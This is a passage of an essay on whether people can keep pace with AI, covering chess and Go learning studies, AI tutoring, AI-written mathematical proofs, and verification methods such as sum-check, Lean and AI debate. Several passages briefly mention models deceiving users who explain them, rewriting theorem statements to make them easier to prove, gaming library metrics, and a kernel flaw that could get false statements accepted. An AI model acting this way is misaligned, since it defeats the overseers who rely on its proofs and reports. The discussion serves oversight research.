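| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | +25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +16 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | +6 |

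Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the puzzles were all equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred. But nearly half of the improvement came from one player. The other three improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily be luck.

Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They describe no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so players may have improved because the second set was easier or because they had got used to this kind of puzzle. In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

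The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another.

In one lesson, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn move was clever. They found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and in two of four afterwards.

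A chess blogger doubts that such cases involve new concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses. They may miss the move because they overlook something several moves later, or because it is hard to weigh one idea against another. AlphaZero would then be ahead mainly because it calculates better, which puzzles can't teach. Schut and colleagues agree that computing power can't be passed on, but they think people can still learn the ideas it uncovers. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in when it applies familiar ideas. For example, it puts less weight on losing pieces and more on space.

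The grandmasters also received very little explanation. They saw which moves AlphaZero chose and how the game might continue, but had to work out the reasons themselves. Schut and colleagues relied on the players' skill because people and AlphaZero have no common language for its concepts. The method may therefore work much less well for people who aren't already near the top of their field.

### What Go players learned

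Go provides far more data. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within two years professionals could study with superhuman programs at home. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

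The quality of human play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the change, novel moves reduced players' winning chances by an average of about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 percentage points.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), examined whether Go players learn more when they can see an AI's analysis as well as its moves. It covered 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. Their play hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when people could see only the moves it made. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Leela Zero showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after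 each, and the predicted continuation.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Go players who were serving had little access to programs like Leela Zero, and their moves didn't get noticeably better after its release. This makes it less likely that the other players would have improved without such programs. But far fewer players were serving at any one time, so a real improvement among them would have been harder to detect.

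Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning, not just its moves. "Reasoning" seems too strong a word for a list of probabilities and continuations, which doesn't include reasons for the moves. Players could also try out any position on Leela Zero at home, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo, so the benefit may have come from practice with feedback. Either way, how people could use the machine seems to have mattered more than its superhuman strength.

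### Memorised moves or better judgment

Players could have improved by memorising what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. Play still improved between moves 21 and 50.
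- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. Human play still became more original after 2016.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the improvement, but they don't show that players understood why the moves worked. A player might learn a general habit, such as invading a corner early, and apply it successfully in new positions without being able to justify it.

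Shin and colleagues found the improvement mostly in each player's first 50 moves, which suggests something between memorisation and full understanding. Later moves were about as far from the program's standard as before, perhaps because middle-game positions are so complex and vary so much between games. Players seem to have learned patterns that recur often enough to be worth learning, as people do when they acquire chunks, without learning to calculate like the machine.

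### Better play and a remaining gap

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves made from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 professional Go players, who are not allowed to use AI programs during a match. Before these programs became available, the average human move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, so players had closed just under a third of the gap, mainly by making fewer large mistakes. Younger players improved more than older ones.

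The players clearly improved in absolute terms, and they kept that improvement without the machine's help. But the measure compares human moves from every year with the choices of the same program, while new programs kept getting stronger, so it doesn't show whether people narrowed the gap with the best machine of the day. The essayist Henrik Karlsson says they did not keep up, and Scientific American suggests that even the improved players might not beat superhuman programs consistently.

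These data also can't show whether the improvement was a one-off gain or the start of continuing growth, because they cover only a few years after the programs appeared. The two would look much the same over that time, particularly if players were learning the most useful patterns first.

### A machine that adapts to its student

AlphaZero and Leela Zero showed everyone the same kind of analysis, whatever they already knew. A human tutor does better by finding out what confuses a student. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should do this when they explain themselves. Their approach has three parts:

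- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that the user didn't ask for.
- The explanation develops over a long conversation.
- The model builds a picture of what the user knows and where they are confused, while the user builds a picture of how the model works.

Agentic interpretability relies on the model's cooperation, whereas most interpretability research inspects a model from outside or takes it apart. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then design puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. It could also name a new concept so that the two could discuss it. The name would make the concept easier to hold in working memory and combine with others.

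The proposal addresses a weakness in the grandmaster study, where players could not ask why AlphaZero had rejected their own move. But the talking AlphaZero is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues argue for the research more than they show that the approach works. They also expect the approach to be hard to evaluate, because each conversation depends on the person's replies. Two students never get quite the same lesson, so researchers can't easily repeat one or isolate what helped.

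They warn that the method may be unsuitable if a model is deceptive. Such a model could omit important facts about its own behaviour or mislead the user, and knowing what the user believes would presumably help it do so. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the model's internal workings. They suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering parts of its network, and check its account against the results. They see the present, while models are mostly cooperative, as an opportunity for people to catch up.

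Games offer some protection against misleading lessons because a player who learns a bad idea will lose more often, whatever the teacher says. People have no such check when an AI teaches them about its own goals, or about a scientific question that nobody can yet test, so a persuasive false explanation could feel the same as a true one.

### Help that leaves people worse off

Even an honest assistant can harm learning by making practice too easy. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with the language model GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface. During practice they scored 48% higher than students without AI, but they scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Many had apparently used the model to get answers.

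Other students used a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher, but they did only about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI. These safeguards largely prevented the harm but did not clearly improve what students could do alone. The experiment used one model on a small part of one school's curriculum, so a better tutor might do more.

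The Go players had the same temptation at home and still improved. One likely reason is that they knew they would have to play without the program, and their income depended on those games. Most people who use AI at work will not be tested without it.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their joint decisions with the AI were no more accurate than when they saw the advice without explanations. This is a serious problem for oversight, because overseers need to notice wrong answers.

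### A race against complexity

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. An explanation has to be short, because too much information overwhelms the reader. As models get larger, an explanation of the same length must leave out more detail, so it becomes a less accurate account of what the model did. Pictures can convey more than text, but they also have a limit.

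A model's training data are also more than any one person could read. Sarkar estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them all.

A larger system doesn't always need a longer explanation, so the number of parameters in a model doesn't measure how much there is to explain. Carter and Nielsen give the example of ordinary matter, which may contain 10²³ molecules but behaves in ways that people can predict from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Temperature leaves out almost all the detail about the molecules, but very little of that detail matters for boiling water.

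Sarkar makes a similar point himself. Engineers can describe how a fluid flows without mentioning its particles, and a model's individual parameters may likewise be the wrong level at which to explain it. His conclusion that explanation may never keep up with models therefore depends on whether most of what they learn has a short description at some higher level. Boldness in fonts has one, but the best move in a complicated middle game of Go may not, which would fit the lack of improvement in that part of the game.

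Sarkar thinks failing to explain AI models would be less worrying than it sounds. He notes that people explain their actions to one another without describing their neurons, and that astronomers predicted the movements of the planets for centuries with a wrong theory. Much everyday use of AI also carries low stakes, so a model can still be useful without an explanation.

This is reasonable for a spelling corrector but less reassuring where people have to oversee the machine, because they can't tell when a wrong theory that usually predicts well will fail. Sarkar also expects that very advanced models might learn to favour explanations that serve another purpose, such as keeping users engaged.

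### How much people gain from an hour of study

Most of this evidence compares learning with an AI teacher to learning without one. To find out whether people can keep pace with machines, researchers would have to measure how much people learn from an hour of study, and how that changes as the AI teacher gets better.

Let M be the machine's capability and let g be what a person gains in unaided ability from an hour of study with it. Suppose that

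g = c × M^β,

where c is a constant and β measures how much a better teacher helps. If β is 0, an hour with a brilliant machine teaches no more than an hour with a mediocre one, and someone who studies for the same time each week improves in a straight line. If β is 1, a machine twice as capable teaches twice as much per hour.

When machine capability doubles every D months, human ability doubles every D/β months in the long run. With D = 4 and β = 0.5, human ability would double every eight months, so people would make compounding gains but still fall behind. To keep pace with a fixed amount of study, they would need β to be at least 1. Since the rate at which they take in information does not rise, the understanding they gain from each bit would have to double every four months. β could even be negative if the machine's ideas became so advanced that its lessons were harder to follow.

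Several studies come near this measurement.

| Study | What varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Ability before and after a fixed set of lessons | Teachers of different strength, and a control group |
| Shin and colleagues (2021) | No superhuman program, its moves alone, or its full analysis | Hours of study |
| Choi and colleagues | Play before and after superhuman programs | Hours of study, and teachers of different strength |
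| Bastani and colleagues | Two ways of teaching with the same model | Teachers of different strength |

A comparison by Choi and colleagues hints that the teacher's strength matters. Research on early chess computers, which were weaker than the best players, found that they mainly helped people who had lacked skill and training opportunities. Choi and colleagues found that Go programs that could beat anyone helped professionals at every level. But chess and Go are different games, the two technologies were decades apart, and Go programs also gave better feedback, so the comparison can't be used to estimate β.

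Researchers could run a direct experiment in chess, because they can save versions of a program as it improves. They could randomly assign similar players to several versions, all stronger than the players, and give everyone the same number of hours of study. Each player would solve new positions alone, explain their choices and look for bad moves hidden among the program's recommendations. The scores would need a scale with no upper limit, because the percentage of puzzles solved can't keep doubling. Chess would still be a favourable case, because players can test every lesson in a game.

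## Mathematics as a test: proofs produced faster than people absorb them

If cognitive tools can keep people in step with machines anywhere, mathematics is a likely place. Once a proof is in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, whether or not anyone understands it. That is a stricter test than in chess, where players can test a lesson by playing more games. In most fields, someone who can't follow an AI system's reasoning can't tell whether it is too advanced for them or wrong. In mathematics they can often rule out error, so they lack only understanding. Mathematics also has the most highly developed notation of any field, with hundreds of levels of definitions built on one another.

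### From ten lemmas to 722 manuscripts

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians began First Proof, a project to test how much AI systems can help with research. They published ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together the two companies solved as many as eight of the ten. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Typical faults were overstated citations and crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations.

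The second round, in June, covered only publicly available models, which the organisers ran themselves. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best of the four systems, from ETH Zurich, solved six of ten new problems. Thirty mathematicians assessed the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading them a "painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

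The supply of proofs then grew far more than these scores suggest, because OpenAI was using models it had not released. At the start of August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to long-open problems, with Lean proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

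OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious errors.

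Few of the manuscripts have been read carefully. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming to go through.

First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work checking takes. Its graders met for two days in June. If all 30 worked both days, and each of the four systems answered all ten problems, each answer took a day and a half of one grader's time. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take one person 1,083 days, or just over four working years. If any mathematician could check any manuscript, the more than 8,000 who signed a statement criticising an earlier OpenAI announcement could finish in about an hour each. But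 because of the burden of knowledge, most of the manuscripts can be read by only a few specialists. The estimate also allows no time for learning anything from the proofs.

The earlier announcement concerned a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's model developed a solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Mathematicians were still trying to follow it nearly two months later. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. Readers of the paper may therefore have spent weeks on a different argument from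 the one the computer checked.

### What specialists could and couldn't follow

One of the ten August results extended a theorem about games for two players who can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. When they play several copies of a game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of copies. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. For example, with n = 100 copies, a chance of 1/n would be 1%, while a chance of 1/2ⁿ would be less than one in 10³⁰.

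In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote on 2 August that he did not yet understand the new proof. He thought he might check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach, what wider theory it belonged to, or what else it could prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT these questions and found its mixture of jargon from several fields frustrating. The manuscript covered routine preparations at length, then introduced the decisive step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but wrote that this "doesn't give me any understanding".

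His post is a first impression, and he expected to understand the proof in time, so it is evidence of a delay, not a permanent barrier. But he had spent years on the problem, and the proof started where his own had stopped, so most other readers would presumably need longer.

Another specialist found it easier to write a new proof than to understand the AI's. *Even more on AI and math* is by a computer scientist who had posed a problem in 2015 that nobody had solved. After running for nearly an hour, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a proof more than seven pages long. The specialist struggled to see the idea behind it or to remember all its notation, and then found a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. The result was therefore not too complicated for people, even if the AI's proof was. Knowing which answer to aim for helped, but the work still took long enough that the specialist fell behind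 on other things.

People have absorbed some AI proofs quickly. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked systems built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a problem about embedding spheres in other spaces. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Vakil says they could follow the proof "line by line", and that it showed them how the general argument should work. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught people something new.

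Adapting a technique is good evidence of understanding it. But Vakil's group had chosen its own problem and guided the work, and the unit distance result was famous enough to attract many experts at once. Hundreds of manuscripts released on the same day can't all get that much attention.

### Whether understanding is the real product

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that a scarcity of proofs could turn into an overload. People would then spend less time finding proofs and more time checking them, explaining them and fitting them into textbooks and wider theories. They would also have to decide which results matter. Tao told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians will be able to solve thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically. They could then learn something from a large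 collection of proofs without reading each one, but they would not learn why any particular result holds.

Litt imagines that this might end with a library in which superintelligent AI systems have stored every possible proof. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would start reading right away, because their job is to understand things. His thought experiment suggests that people would still have worthwhile work to do, but not that they would keep pace, since the AI systems would already have found every proof.

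In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis explains why mathematicians who want understanding have rewarded theorems. Proving a hard theorem used to require new concepts, so anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly improved people's understanding too. Bessis is known for solving a conjecture, but he values the definitions he invented along the way more. AI breaks this link because it can find a proof without giving people a useful new concept.

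Bessis gives the example of Maryna Viazovska's prizewinning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The startup Math Inc used AI to translate it into 200,000 lines of Lean. Experts in formal mathematics objected, partly because the code lacked a clear set of definitions and lemmas for others to build on. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. MathLib would hold the part people understand, and a second library, which he calls "Mathslop", would hold correct results whose proofs no human has understood.

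Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its "residue". A computer can copy a theorem effortlessly, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding. Machines can now take over responsibility for correctness, which he considers the easier half of the work. The other half is reading, repairing and teaching a proof until others can build on it, which takes years and which nobody pays for directly.

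If Collas is right, the gap is harder to close, because the number of theorems grows with computing power, while understanding grows only with the time people spend on it. He and Bessis are fair to say that producing theorems faster is not the same as doing mathematics better. But neither can show that people understand more each year, since, as Bessis admits, nobody has a benchmark for understanding. Both accept that machines may eventually choose good concepts themselves.

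### Those who expect people to fall behind

Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, fears that fewer people will spend years developing deep expertise. Within a decade or two, the literature could grow enormously without any human community truly understanding it. Twice, an AI model's first attempt solved a problem he had already spent considerable time on.

The computer scientist who replaced the seven-page proof with a shorter one has a similar worry. They could write the shorter proof only because they had spent years proving related results, and they doubt they would have done that work if they could have pressed a button and waited an hour for each answer. Yuen also says he learned a lot of mathematics during his long struggle with the earlier theorem. If students skip that struggle, fewer people will be able to read the growing number of unread proofs.

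More mathematicians would help, but the computer scientist considers rapid growth in academia unlikely. Mathematicians may also lose motivation. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire thinks his colleagues are deceiving themselves when they say they could be happy judging and appreciating machine proofs. He compares them to authors in a library that already contains every possible masterpiece. The authors would probably keep writing, but he asks why anyone should make them endure it. Litt imagines nearly the same library, but he and Hampshire disagree about whether people would want to work there. The answer probably depends on the person.

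These forecasts assume that machine proofs will stay as hard to absorb as many are now. The difficulty depends partly on how well the proofs are organised, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How AI-written libraries package their results

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares three human-written Lean libraries, including MathLib, with four written by AI. The largest AI library, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as MathLib. Asher and Pellegrino count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it, so they are in effect comparing reviewed libraries with largely unreviewed ones.

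The study measured several signs of whether others can reuse the work. An inline claim is a fact stated and proved within a larger proof, where no other proof can cite it. If ten proofs need the same fact, each has to prove it again. If the fact were a lemma, a reader would have to understand it only once. A private declaration has a name, but only the file that contains it can use it. A result that the library uses only once may make a long proof easier to read, but it doesn't shorten any other proof.

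| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Private declarations | Text in declarations used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathLib | People | 0.21 | 1.1% | 31% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 4.1% | 36% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 3.4% | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 17.2% | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 14.0% | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 18.7% | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 37.1% | 61% |

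The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI libraries and 10 to 17 in the human ones. The AI libraries therefore seem to keep more of their reasoning inside individual proofs, where people and machines can't reuse it to make later proofs easier. The last column gives weaker support, since two of the AI libraries have less text in declarations used once than PhysLib does.

Purpose explains part of the difference. MathLib's contributors also keep an archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review. It has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, but only 3.3% of its declarations are private. When the goal is a single theorem, there is less reason to turn each step into a lemma, whether a person or a machine writes the proof. Subject matters too, since the rate of inline claims varies 17-fold between areas of MathLib. CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject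 and their rates still differ about fivefold, but they also differ in size and aim.

Age may explain more of the contrast, because people have been reorganising MathLib for years and the AI libraries are new. Apart from MathLib, the sample contains only two human libraries and four AI ones. Asher and Pellegrino calculated several dozen statistics and reported those that best illustrated the differences, which probably makes the contrast look sharper than it is. They have not yet tested whether the measures improve when someone reorganises a library, or whether the measures match what reviewers mean by quality. No readers took part, so the census measures how reusable the work is, not how well anyone understands it.

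### Whether AI can do the repackaging

One remedy would be to have AI reorganise its own proofs, but in the spring of 2026 Bessis judged that the best models had almost no ability to do this. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the task canonisation. It means turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library mathematics, which often involves changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem itself.

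Tools for parts of the task already exist. Asher and Pellegrino mention Proof-Refactor, which extracts lemmas from proofs, and ProofOptimizer, which shortens machine-written ones. They also cite a discouraging result by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, who studied two systems in which language models built their own libraries of lemmas and functions. The systems rarely reused what they had stored.

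AI can also write explanations of formal proofs quickly. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of physicists, who at first kept it private. When the committee released the Lean code, other groups used AI agents to derive similar documents within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post that disputes the importance of the result. The committee later released the full manuscript, which *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the same blog, dismisses as "slop". Neither post reports whether the agents' documents helped anyone understand the proof.

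In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases. Some of the problems Yuen described should be easy to fix, since a model could put the main idea first and mark which steps are routine. Answering his other questions, about why the approach makes sense and what else it could prove, requires concepts that may not be in the proof.

Good concepts are hard to train for. A computer can count lines instantly, but Collas points out that a concept's value depends on how much people can later build on it, which nobody knows when they first judge it. A system trained to score well on measures like those in the census could also raise its scores without making any proof easier to understand, for example by deleting the word "private" from every declaration in Atlas.

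## Checking a result without understanding it

Hardly anyone could read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but people may be able to find out which are correct without reading them. Checking is often much easier than solving. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute or two to check, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer. The difference can be far larger. Some encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to make a given 600-digit number. Nobody has published a way to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a laptop can check a proposed answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the two primes.

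NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the hardest of these, every known method of finding the evidence takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the time to check it grows far more slowly. Unless a much faster method exists, the advantage of checking over finding keeps growing as the problems get larger.

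But many claims have no short piece of evidence. A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nothing so simple proves that a large puzzle has no solution, or that it has exactly 3,812. A checker can do better with claims like these by asking questions.

### A sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms in 100 rounds

Suppose a system has 100 switches, each off (0) or on (1), and someone wants to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings satisfy a list of conditions. A computer that tested a trillion settings a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. A far more powerful machine, the prover, gives an answer. The sum-check protocol lets a weak computer, the checker, test that answer in 100 short rounds.

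The checker begins by turning the conditions into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. This produces a polynomial F that equals 1 for every setting that satisfies the conditions and 0 for every other setting, so the number of good settings is the sum of F over all 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Both sides replace every number with its remainder after division by a large prime, q. They then proceed as follows:

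1. The prover states the total, a. It also sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which should be the sum of F over all settings of the other 99 switches.
2. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = a. It then picks a random number r₁ between 0 and q − 1 and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover fixes the first variable at r₁ and sends g₂, which should be the sum over the remaining 98 switches. The checker confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and picks r₂.
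4. They continue until every variable has a random value. The checker then calculates F(r₁, …, r₁₀₀) for itself and compares the result with g₁₀₀(r₁₀₀).

For example, let F(x, y) = xy + 2x + y and q = 101. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of F are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true total is 7. An honest prover sends g₁(x) = 5x + 1, and the checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 6 = 7. If r₁ is 10, then g₁(10) = 51. The prover sends g₂(y) = 11y + 20, and the checker confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 20 + 31 = 51. If r₂ is 5, then g₂(5) = 75, which matches F(10, 5).

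A prover that claims the total is 8 has to send a false polynomial, such as 6x + 1, to pass the first check. This polynomial agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the random number r₁ is anything else, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round, and in the last round the checker calculates the true value directly. The prover can't prepare for the random numbers because it learns each one only after sending its polynomial.

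Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With N variables, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most

N × d / q,

as *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains. If N is 100, each switch appears in at most three conditions (so d is 3), and q is the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the chance of error is less than one in 10³⁵. The prover sends only four numbers per round. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in all 400 of them in about 85 minutes, though they would want a computer for the arithmetic.

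Each additional switch doubles the number of settings but adds only one round. If the number of switches machines can handle grows by one every four months, the checker needs one more round every four months to keep up. People would need this exponential reach to keep pace with machines, but it applies only to verification. The checker learns how many settings satisfy the conditions, but not why.

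### How far interactive proofs reach

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that interactive proofs cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One such problem is working out who wins a chess-like game when both sides play perfectly, on a board of any size and with a limit on the number of moves. Even if a forced win for White has no short explanation, a prover that had worked through every line of play could convince a weak checker of it in a reasonable number of rounds. A checker can therefore verify some results whose explanations may be too long for anyone to understand.

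The theorem assumes that the prover can do the enormous calculation and that someone can state the problem exactly. The method is also useful for smaller calculations. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes several efficient protocols developed from sum-check.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel of a proof checker such as Lean is a fairly small program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The programs and AI systems that find the proof can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks what they produce. Longer proofs take longer to check, but the computer does that work. A person has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

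That reading is essential because the kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone writes "greater than 2 and less than 3" by mistake. No whole number fits, so the statement is trivially true. The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it, and the real theorem would remain unproved. An AI system can also cause this kind of error. Derek Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes rewrite a statement into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent.

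Lean's official guide therefore advises people who don't trust the source of a proof to write the statement themselves on a secure system. A tool called Comparator then builds the proof in isolation, checks that it proves their statement, and runs it through the kernel again. The guide recommends this only for high-risk cases, which now include "unaligned AI".

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a fault that a malicious program could have used to get any statement accepted, even by Comparator, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk, though they could all have faults. For an honest proof, a badly written statement is probably a greater danger than a fault in the kernel.

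### Debate before a human judge

Most questions that people ask AI systems have no formal statement for a program to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a person do the checking. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument that the two competing systems chose, instead of everything that could be said about the two places.

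This can save as much work as sum-check. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts for the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that perfectly played debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, even when the judge can do only fairly quick calculations.

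*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed how little the judge has to read. In its cross-examination method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the calculation has s simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps raises the limit by one bit. For about a trillion steps, the limit is 43 bits, which would take a little over four seconds to read at 10 bits per second.

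These theorems assume that the judge always decides the final small point correctly and that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say people have to test in each setting. In their test, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The pixels were always genuine, but human judges also have to deal with misleading arguments.

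### Breaking a question into small parts

Debate follows one path through an argument, but people could also cover the whole argument by dividing it among many workers. The research organisation Ought called this factored cognition and ran experiments to see whether people could work this way. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a person splitting a hard task into smaller ones that someone can each finish in a manageable time.

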